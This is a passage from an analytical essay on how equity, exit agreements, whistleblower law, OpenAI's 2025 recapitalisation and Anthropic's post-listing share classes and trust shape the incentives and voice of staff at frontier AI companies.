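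On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms and would remove such terms from its standard exit papers. According to CNBC, it made an exception where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. These were probably negotiated agreements with senior people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees, so some may still be bound.

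The claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence about the threat's effect, because the company has no reason to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet. The better evidence of pressure is that people with millions of dollars at stake signed a lifelong promise and received nothing new in return.

### Equal access to share sales

The May release did not settle who could sell their equity. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been offered the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. That statement left open how the company decided who was eligible and how much each person could sell.

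Former employees had received worse terms. In at least two tender offers, they could sell up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees, and they usually had to sell months later. OpenAI aimed for roughly one sale a year. At those limits, a current employee with $8 million of vested units could sell all of them at once, while a former employee would need about four years.

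Former staff who had joined competitors formed a third group and sold through separate private deals. OpenAI said this protected sensitive information, because it had to share certain facts with everyone in the same tender offer and had previously disclosed unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That concern is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why former employees who hadn't joined competitors had a lower limit on sales.

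In June 2024, OpenAI changed these rules. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, former staff working at competitors could join the official tender offers, and the company would not enforce the clause allowing forced buyouts, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It still gave current staff priority when people wanted to sell more shares than investors wanted to buy.

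This preference could greatly reduce how much former staff can sell. Suppose investors will buy $1 billion of units, current staff offer $900 million and former staff offer $400 million. If everyone had to cut their sales by the same proportion, each person would sell about 77% of what they offered. If current staff had full priority, they would sell everything they offered and former staff would sell a quarter.

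OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to include former staff. The looser rules applied to the sale in late 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that the planned 2025 sale also included former employees. They could sell in August 2026 too. These reports don't give individual allocations, so outsiders can't check whether critics got the same terms as others.

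### Anthropic's past exit agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, but it said it had never tied them to vested equity. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in 2024 that standard severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States had included such terms. McCandlish said Anthropic had recognised that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce existing ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

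Severance is new money, which companies typically offer to people they dismiss or lay off. Someone earning $400,000 a year who turns down three months' severance gives up $100,000 and keeps all her vested shares. The money could still be hard to refuse for a person who has just lost her job, but losing it is a much smaller threat than losing several million dollars she has already earned.

The secrecy of Anthropic's agreements was harder to defend. McCandlish first wrote that some had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then said that Anthropic did not deny offering confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to disclose them. The former employee later reported being fully released. While such agreements stay secret, outsiders may assume that a silent former employee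 has no complaints.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

Kokotajlo and 12 others argued in the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. The signers who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous.

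The letter asked companies to make four commitments. The first was not to prohibit criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits. This would rule out excluding critics from a tender offer as well as cancelling their equity. The second was to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and the third was to support open criticism. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

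The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could be wrong about the danger and reveal valuable research or a security weakness. The request about vested benefits carries no such risk. OpenAI adopted much of that request within weeks, when it changed its rules on share sales. The letter may have contributed to the change, but former employees had been asking about access to sales since May, and the press had already reported their complaints.

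In July 2024, lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Huang, summarising The Washington Post's report, writes that the letter accused the company of unlawfully restricting staff from communicating with regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

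An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, and in 2023 one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 to settle a case over its separation agreements. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI, and a fine of that size would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

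### Who can report what

The SEC rule covers breaches of securities law, which have little to do with most AI risks. California passed a more specific law in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose protections took effect in January 2026. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of its AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not become law.

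| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues able to act |
| Proposed federal act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law in AI work, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
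| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An engineer who works on advertising isn't covered by these provisions, even if she discovers such a danger. A general California law protects her if she reports illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may not be illegal.

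Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its staff further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic misled investors about the safety of a model, the Act might protect a safety researcher who reported it. OpenAI's staff generally won't have the same protection until OpenAI is listed.

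### Whether losing equity counts as retaliation

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees for protected reports, and from using contracts that prevent such reports. It doesn't mention equity or tender offers. Cancelling someone's vested shares because she wrote to the attorney general would almost certainly count as retaliation, and excluding her from a tender offer for the same reason probably would too. It is less clear whether the law protects former staff, because it defines a covered employee by the duties of the job. No court appears to have settled that question.

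The rules of evidence somewhat favour employees. A worker has to show that her report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This could help a worker in a dispute over a tender offer. If the company let everyone with vested shares sell except one critic, it would have to explain why it excluded her.

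Retaliation is harder for outsiders to identify when a company fires an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. An employee in such a position could also lose unvested shares worth far more than her salary.

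The federal bill would prohibit employers from dismissing, threatening or "in any other manner" discriminating against people who make protected reports. This wording is probably broad enough to cover cancelling their equity or excluding them from share sales. The bill would also make waivers of these rights unenforceable. Its main financial remedy, double back pay, is less suited to AI companies. Someone who lost one year's salary of $300,000 and $8 million of shares would receive $600,000 in double back pay, and would have to recover the value of the shares as other damages.

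*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The EU rules are the clearest on equity. The directive prohibits every form of retaliation, including threats, and lists financial loss as an example. A company that cancelled shares or blocked a sale because of a protected report would very probably violate the directive. The directive also covers former workers and shareholders, so a person who leaves a company but still holds its stock remains protected, and she can't sign these rights away.

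The EU rules protect reports of legal breaches, not all reports of danger. But ignoring a serious risk may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. A bigger limitation is that the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which a researcher in Dublin can use but a colleague in San Francisco probably can't. Even the Dublin researcher may hold her shares under an American contract, which could make them harder to recover.

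Kokotajlo wanted to criticise OpenAI in public, and none of these American measures would clearly protect that. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not interviews with journalists. A developer could exempt official reports in its exit agreement and still ask for silence everywhere else. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who speak publicly therefore depend largely on promises the companies made in 2024. EU law does protect some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

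### Pressure that remains lawful

A company can still offer new money for silence. US law generally allows severance pay in exchange for a non-disparagement agreement if the agreement leaves people free to report to the authorities and respects other limits, such as California's protection for talking about unlawful acts at work. Companies also have wide discretion over bonuses and future stock grants. An employee who criticises her managers and gets a smaller grant the next year may suspect a connection, but she would struggle to prove it.

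A private company can also decide when to hold a share sale and how much staff may sell, provided it keeps to its contracts and doesn't use these powers to punish staff for legally protected reports. OpenAI's past "donation rounds" let current employees give vested equity to charity and receive tax benefits, but could leave out former employees. CNBC reported that the June 2024 policy change did not address this. Now that Anthropic has listed, it loses most of this control over an employee's shares once the lock-up releases them.

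Unvested equity is the largest lawful source of pressure. An employee who resigns usually loses all of it, whatever her reasons. The California Supreme Court upheld this kind of forfeiture in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). A broker had taken part of his pay in restricted stock and resigned before it vested. The court held that he had not yet earned the stock, so the company did not owe it to him as wages.

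Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his unvested equity in September 2026, when he resigned over the dangers of AI. He had worked there for four months and would have received his first shares if he had stayed two more. Anthropic did not have to threaten him for the resignation to cost him money. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

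Companies can let equity vest sooner so that staff lose less of it when they leave. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped requiring new hires to stay for six months before any of their equity vested, as Fortune (2025) reported. They still lose any unvested equity if they leave.

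## Staff stakes in OpenAI's change of legal structure

A recapitalisation can change the value of everyone's equity at once, unlike an exit agreement, which threatens one person's. Someone has to decide how many new shares to exchange for each old claim. The exchange doesn't make the business more valuable, so giving extra shares to staff and investors leaves less for the other owners. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, one percent of the company was worth $5 billion.

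A recapitalisation creates a more direct conflict of interest than a dispute over who should be chief executive, where staff can only guess how the outcome will affect their equity. The board relies on executives for plans and forecasts, so executives who own units help to price their own property. At OpenAI, the other party to the exchange was a charity whose beneficiaries, all of humanity, could not negotiate for themselves.

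### The capped-profit company

In a 2015 email about plans for OpenAI, Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the people building it "get startup-like compensation if it works". When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit subsidiary, it said that investors and employees would receive returns up to a cap and the nonprofit would own everything above it. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million.

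By signing OpenAI's paperwork, staff and investors accepted that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote where the interests of staff and investors might conflict with the mission. A decision to lift the ceilings on returns would seem to fall under the voting rule.

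The profit caps were less firm than they sounded. OpenAI negotiated them separately with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The same post cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a tenfold cap would become a 62-fold one after ten years. It is unclear whether the increase applied to employees. Weiss (2026) argues in the Arizona State Law Journal that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around, partly because owners can benefit indirectly.

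### From the first plan to the final split

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion and pursued charitable projects in areas such as health and education. In May 2025, after a public campaign and pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped part of this plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, 2025) reported that the company still intended to replace profit-sharing units with ordinary stock. Staff and investors would therefore still get the kind of equity they wanted.

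The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The old terms below come from the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, and the new terms come from OpenAI.

| Holder | Before | After | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | About 2%, plus all profit above the ceilings | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
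| Microsoft | Capped claim on profit | Roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former staff and other investors | Capped claims, including PPUs | 47% | $235 billion |

All holders now own the same type of stock, with no cap on how much its value can grow. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rate at which PPUs converted to shares.

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" without saying how much it would be. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could lead the Foundation's safety committee to favour speed over caution. The concern is reasonable, but the old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit was entitled to all the profit above the ceilings and so stood to gain a lot from enormous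 profits.

### What removing a ceiling was worth

At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, the $2 million grant from the earlier example would have been worth $20 million with its tenfold ceiling and $37 million without it. If OpenAI converted the units without applying the ceiling, the employee gained $17 million from the recapitalisation.

OpenAI could also have exchanged the units at their capped value. She would then have received $20 million of stock and made no immediate gain. But the stock could keep rising in value, and at the $730 billion valuation of March 2026 it would have been worth about $29 million, while the old units would have stayed at $20 million.

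Colleagues who joined later had less to gain immediately:

| OpenAI's valuation when it granted $2 million | Value at $500 billion, with ceiling | Value at $500 billion, without ceiling | Valuation at which the ceiling would take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | $20 million | $37 million | $270 billion |
| $86 billion | $11.6 million | $11.6 million | $860 billion |
| $157 billion | $6.4 million | $6.4 million | $1.57 trillion |

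These figures hold only if the reported tenfold ceiling applied and had not risen, the units followed the company's valuation without dilution, and the employee had sold nothing. Otherwise, the gain could be much smaller.

Removing the ceiling also gave some of the longest-serving staff a financial stake in the share price again. For the employee whose grant was made at a $27 billion valuation, each additional $1 billion in OpenAI's valuation was now worth $40,000 to $74,000, depending on how OpenAI converted her units.

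### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old rules, profit above the employee's ceiling would have gone to the nonprofit. Whether 26% of the company was a fair price for that right depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that all the capped holders together could receive, and V the total the company eventually pays out. Ignoring the nonprofit's original 2% and the new warrant, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old rules once V exceeded C, and it now receives 0.26V. The old rules would have given it more if V turns out to be above about 1.35 times C.

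Nobody outside OpenAI knows C, because the company has not disclosed the ceilings. The table uses $1 trillion as an illustration.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit under the old rules | Foundation with 26% | Gain to staff and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion | −$260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

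The change of structure left the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes only one of the world's largest companies, and it also gives the Foundation its money sooner. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". But OpenAI had said in 2019 that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to staff and investors. If OpenAI succeeds on that scale, the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received. Mowshowitz makes this his main complaint in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, where he also doubts that OpenAI would honour the warrant.

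### Who decided and what they owned

The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. The board's members were Altman and seven directors whom OpenAI classed as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. OpenAI's account of the vote mentions no recusal.

Altman held no equity in OpenAI and received none in the recapitalisation, which is good evidence against the simplest accusation, that he changed the structure to give himself shares. He had earlier denied reports that he would get a 7% stake, which would have been worth $35 billion.

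Altman has other financial interests in OpenAI's growth. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the new structure, puts his stakes at more than $2 billion across about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest is about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, which was discussing power sales to OpenAI. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned equity. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. The review calls this "self-dealing". An interest in both companies doesn't show that a contract was unfair, but it means that a director with no OpenAI shares could still gain when OpenAI raised more money and spent it.

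Brockman had by far the largest personal stake to come up in court. He testified in May 2026 that it was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). At the $852 billion valuation used at the trial, that was about 3.5% of the company. The same fraction would have been worth about $17.6 billion when the recapitalisation closed. Brockman was not on the board that approved it, but he was one of the executives with the most to gain from a higher valuation. Outsiders can't work out how much of the $30 billion came from the change without knowing the ceiling on his earlier claim.

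Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a 2017 journal entry that read "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Evidence of what an executive privately wanted is rare in this field. The entry shows that personal wealth was on Brockman's mind, but he wrote it eight years before the recapitalisation, and it doesn't show what else he wanted.

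### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities under state law, so she had standing to bargain for the public that outside critics lacked. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says she opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. One of her aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. The announcement gives no valuation figures, so the public can't check how she assessed this.

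California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes several terms on conflicts of interest.

| Condition | Main limit |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Does not cover pay, fundraising or the date of a listing |
| Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's own board decides who counts as independent |
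| Only independent directors may sit on the pay committee | Sets no limit on awards |
| Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their duties | The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it |
| One more Foundation director must leave or stay off the company's board within a year | Most directors can still serve on both |

The condition on safety is the strongest. The company's charter forbids directors from considering harm to employees' shares when they decide whether to delay the release of a risky model. But this condition binds only directors, not the employees who test the model.

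The agreement also requires conflict of interest policies but does not specify their contents. None of its terms limits what executives or staff could receive in the recapitalisation. It treats the exchange as fair or reasonable for the nonprofit, but Bonta stated that he was relying "solely" on information from OpenAI.

In September 2026, OpenAI met the deadline for adding another Foundation director who was not on the company's board by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By then the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. California's text refers to "one current NFP director". Read literally, that would have meant someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. Delaware asked only for two directors who did not serve on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but gives OpenAI little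 credit for it.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried doubts that OpenAI's directors are very independent in practice, because he thinks Altman chose them. But he doesn't think the new structure constrains them any more than the old one constrained the board in 2023 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Future directors could therefore still defy investors and staff.

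Shareholders also gained the power to remove directors of the company. Not For Private Gain notes that this takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on the ownership at closing, and if all the stock carries votes, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take 90% of the other shares. Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the Foundation, and so could staff if they held more than about 7.3% of the company and voted together. Employees with ordinary stock might thus help to protect a director or to remove one, although their 2023 letter showed that they have had stronger ways to apply pressure.

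### Former employees' objections and OpenAI's answer

In April 2025, while OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, 12 former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). They argued in their brief that giving up control "would fundamentally violate" the nonprofit's mission. They also said OpenAI would betray employees and donors who had joined or supported it because of its commitments (MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025).

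According to the second argument, the old structure was part of OpenAI's bargain with its staff. Someone who had turned down a job at Google to work under a nonprofit might feel cheated by the change even if it made her richer. Any of the 12 who still owned units stood to gain if OpenAI removed the ceilings, so a financial interest in the company doesn't easily explain their objection. Some may have had other interests, such as Markov's job at Anthropic.

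Later that month, former employees, law professors, AI researchers and several Nobel laureates signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) to the two attorneys general. They wrote that lifting the ceilings might be "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. They asked which directors had conflicts of interest and whether any would receive equity, and they called for a board majority with no direct or indirect personal interest in the business.

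OpenAI argued that it needed the change to compete for money and people. In a court filing that the letter quotes, it said its rivals could offer "conventional equity" to investors and to employees who wanted a stake in what they were building. Some investors had insisted on the right to be repaid with interest if OpenAI didn't simplify its structure. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* recounts that investors had also reportedly disliked nonprofit control since the board dismissed Altman.

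The letter answered that OpenAI's structure was always meant to put it at some competitive disadvantage, and that the company had not explained why simpler equity required ending nonprofit control. The outcome supports the critics on the second point, because OpenAI got ordinary stock and SoftBank's money with the nonprofit still in control.

The need to attract investors is a stronger argument for the change than the need to recruit staff. SoftBank's terms made $10 billion of investment depend on the change, whereas OpenAI had grown from about 770 employees to roughly 4,000 in two years while paying them in profit participation units (PPUs). This growth isn't conclusive, because recruits may have accepted the units partly because they expected a conversion. But the tenfold ceiling on the units' value mattered little to new staff, since someone who joined at a valuation of $300 billion would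 have reached it only at $3 trillion.

The largest immediate gains from lifting the ceilings went to people OpenAI had hired years earlier. The best business reason for lifting them is retention, since an employee whose unvested units have reached their ceiling gains nothing more from the company's growth. OpenAI could instead have granted such employees new stock and kept the old ceilings. This would have left more of the old profit rights with the nonprofit, but it would have been more complicated, and investors wanted simplicity.

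### Court rulings and later scrutiny

The court refused to accept the former employees' brief. According to the order, quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, the brief made factual claims and did not help with the legal issues then before the judge. The court did not rule on whether the former employees were right.

Musk's own claims went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He sought up to $134 billion, the removal of both men and the reversal of the recapitalisation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. On 18 May, an advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides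 with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jurors answered only questions about time limits, not whether anyone had enriched himself at the charity's expense. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped. There is therefore sworn evidence that Brockman has a $30 billion financial interest, but no court has found that he obtained it improperly. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026), but no appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

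Neither attorney general has withdrawn the decision not to object to the recapitalisation. On 15 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face and other security incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety and obstructing his investigation, but does not challenge the recapitalisation. Separately, a House committee opened an investigation into Altman's outside investments, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine his dealings before OpenAI goes public.

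The 2025 agreement may also change. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. In that case, employees waiting to sell their shares would have a financial interest in weakening the nonprofit's control.

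## Employee votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff got a formal vote when the company went public in November 2026, through a class of stock that carries no claim on profit. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in November 2023, so their power came from threatening to leave. Anthropic's listing separated voting power from financial stakes throughout the company. Some of its largest owners have almost no votes, and the trustees who choose most of the board own no shares.

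### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
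| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

The general vote decides most questions put to shareholders and fills three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The founders' 50.1% counts in the general vote, and the trust fills its seats separately, so neither group outvotes the other in a single ballot.

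After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, all of it in Class N. If either company sells shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become Class A and gain votes. The new votes count within the fixed 49.9%, so they dilute the votes of the public and staff but not the founders' majority.

Two charities have also given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote their shares in the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two irrevocable proxies, which are among the company's filings.

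### How the founders' share works

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them are enough. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority, but if one abstains, the other six could tie. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the result, and employees with Class A shares would have some influence on it.

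A founder can lose their place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report on an early copy of the prospectus (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). The rule on selling is loose, as Lichtenberg writes that founders can give away 98% of their shares and keep their say. A founder with 240 million shares would then have 4.8 million left, worth about $400 million at the listing price. Seven founders at that minimum would together own around 0.2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

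The share lapses once the group has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Before then, if only three founders remain, two of them would be a majority and could hold control. The early copy also counted the founders' successors and provided for a transition period, so the share might outlast the original seven.

When it lapses, Class A holders alone will fill the three seats. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. An investor who bought many Class A shares would then need several annual elections to replace the directors shareholders elect, and would still face the trust's majority on the board.

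### The trust's seats

The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before appointing someone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so at least one person with a very large stake hears about a new trustee before the appointment. She can object, but Zinner describes only a right to notice, not a veto.

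Reports differ on how much power the trust has. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be right if the trust acts through the directors it elects. The trustees can't order a delay themselves, but they can choose directors who will vote for one and remove directors who won't.

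Directors elected by the trust form a majority of the board only if the trust fills all its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from early October (loops, 2026), counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one empty trust seat. The trust had not filled that seat since a director resigned in May. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. For about five months before the listing, then, the trust did not use its right to elect a majority of the board.

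### What Class E gives employees

Anthropic issues Class E stock to employees other than the co-founders. Benjamin Mann, who is not part of the founders' joint company, could be one of the wealthiest Class E holders or hold no Class E stock, depending on how the charter defines a co-founder.

The cover of the prospectus limits Class E to "certain limited matters", and Popular AI calls them "specified protections". Neither lists them. The wording suggests that employees can approve or block changes to the company's structure, but not that they can elect directors, set pay or decide when to release a model. Employees who own Class A shares can use those in the general vote, but the founders have a majority there without the employees' votes.

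Class E shares carry no claim on profit, but Anthropic could still either give every employee the same number or give more to people with larger equity awards or longer service. The choice would greatly change who has power. If the investment firm Hill's estimates are right, at least 2,500 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have no more than $10 million of equity each. Together they own at most $25 billion, or about 11% of the staff's estimated $232 billion.

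| How votes are allocated | Share of votes for the 2,500 employees with the least equity |
|---|---|
| One vote per person | 47% |
| In proportion to equity | At most 11% |

Under the first method, a recent hire on a safety team has as much say as an early engineer with $200 million. Under the second, Class E would largely reproduce the power that money already gives in Class A.

Rijo reports that an employee loses her Class E stock if she goes to work for a competitor. She would normally keep her vested Class A shares and their ordinary votes. The rule has an obvious purpose, because someone who works for OpenAI shouldn't help decide how Anthropic governs itself. But people who leave Anthropic over its safety practices may well work next at another AI company, and they would then lose their Class E vote on the matters they know about.

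Rijo mentions only the rule on competitors, so an employee who resigns to join a university or a nonprofit might keep her vote. Former staff could then eventually form a large part of the Class E electorate. They would no longer have a manager who could pressure them, though many would still own Anthropic shares. If employees instead lose their vote whenever they leave, the company can shape the electorate by deciding whom to hire and dismiss.

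### The earlier rule for overriding the trust

Before the listing, the power to override the trustees lay mainly with founders and investors. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about an earlier charter, quotes two routes to the required majority. One needed three separate approvals:

- 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders
- 50% of the Series A preferred stock, which early investors had bought
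- 75% of the other voting preferred stock

The alternative required 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's share. Employees who weren't founders had no say in the first route. In the second, their voting shares counted the same as anyone else's, and any group with more than 15% of the votes could block it.

It was never quite clear how this fitted with the rest of the charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also finds that the trust's share would exist forever unless the trustees chose to convert it, a reading its author thought "seems crazy". loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the September 2026 charter. Converting the trust's share to ordinary stock required the trustees' consent and large majorities of several classes.

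A shareholder override could still exist in another document. The charter sets out what the trust's share can do, while the trust agreement sets out who the trustees are and how someone can change or end the trust. Shareholders who can't change the share's powers might still be able to change the rules for the trustees who vote it. So loops presumed that any override was in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic published it later that month as an exhibit to its prospectus.

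The first of the old routes could not have continued unchanged after the listing, because preferred stock normally becomes common stock when a company goes public. Anthropic therefore needed a new way to define the majority. It could have given the investors' former role to public shareholders, to employees or to nobody.

### Whether founders and employees can override it now

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He included this in a list of takeaways but did not give the voting threshold they would need. The ownership figures allow a partial check of whether the two groups' ordinary votes would be enough.

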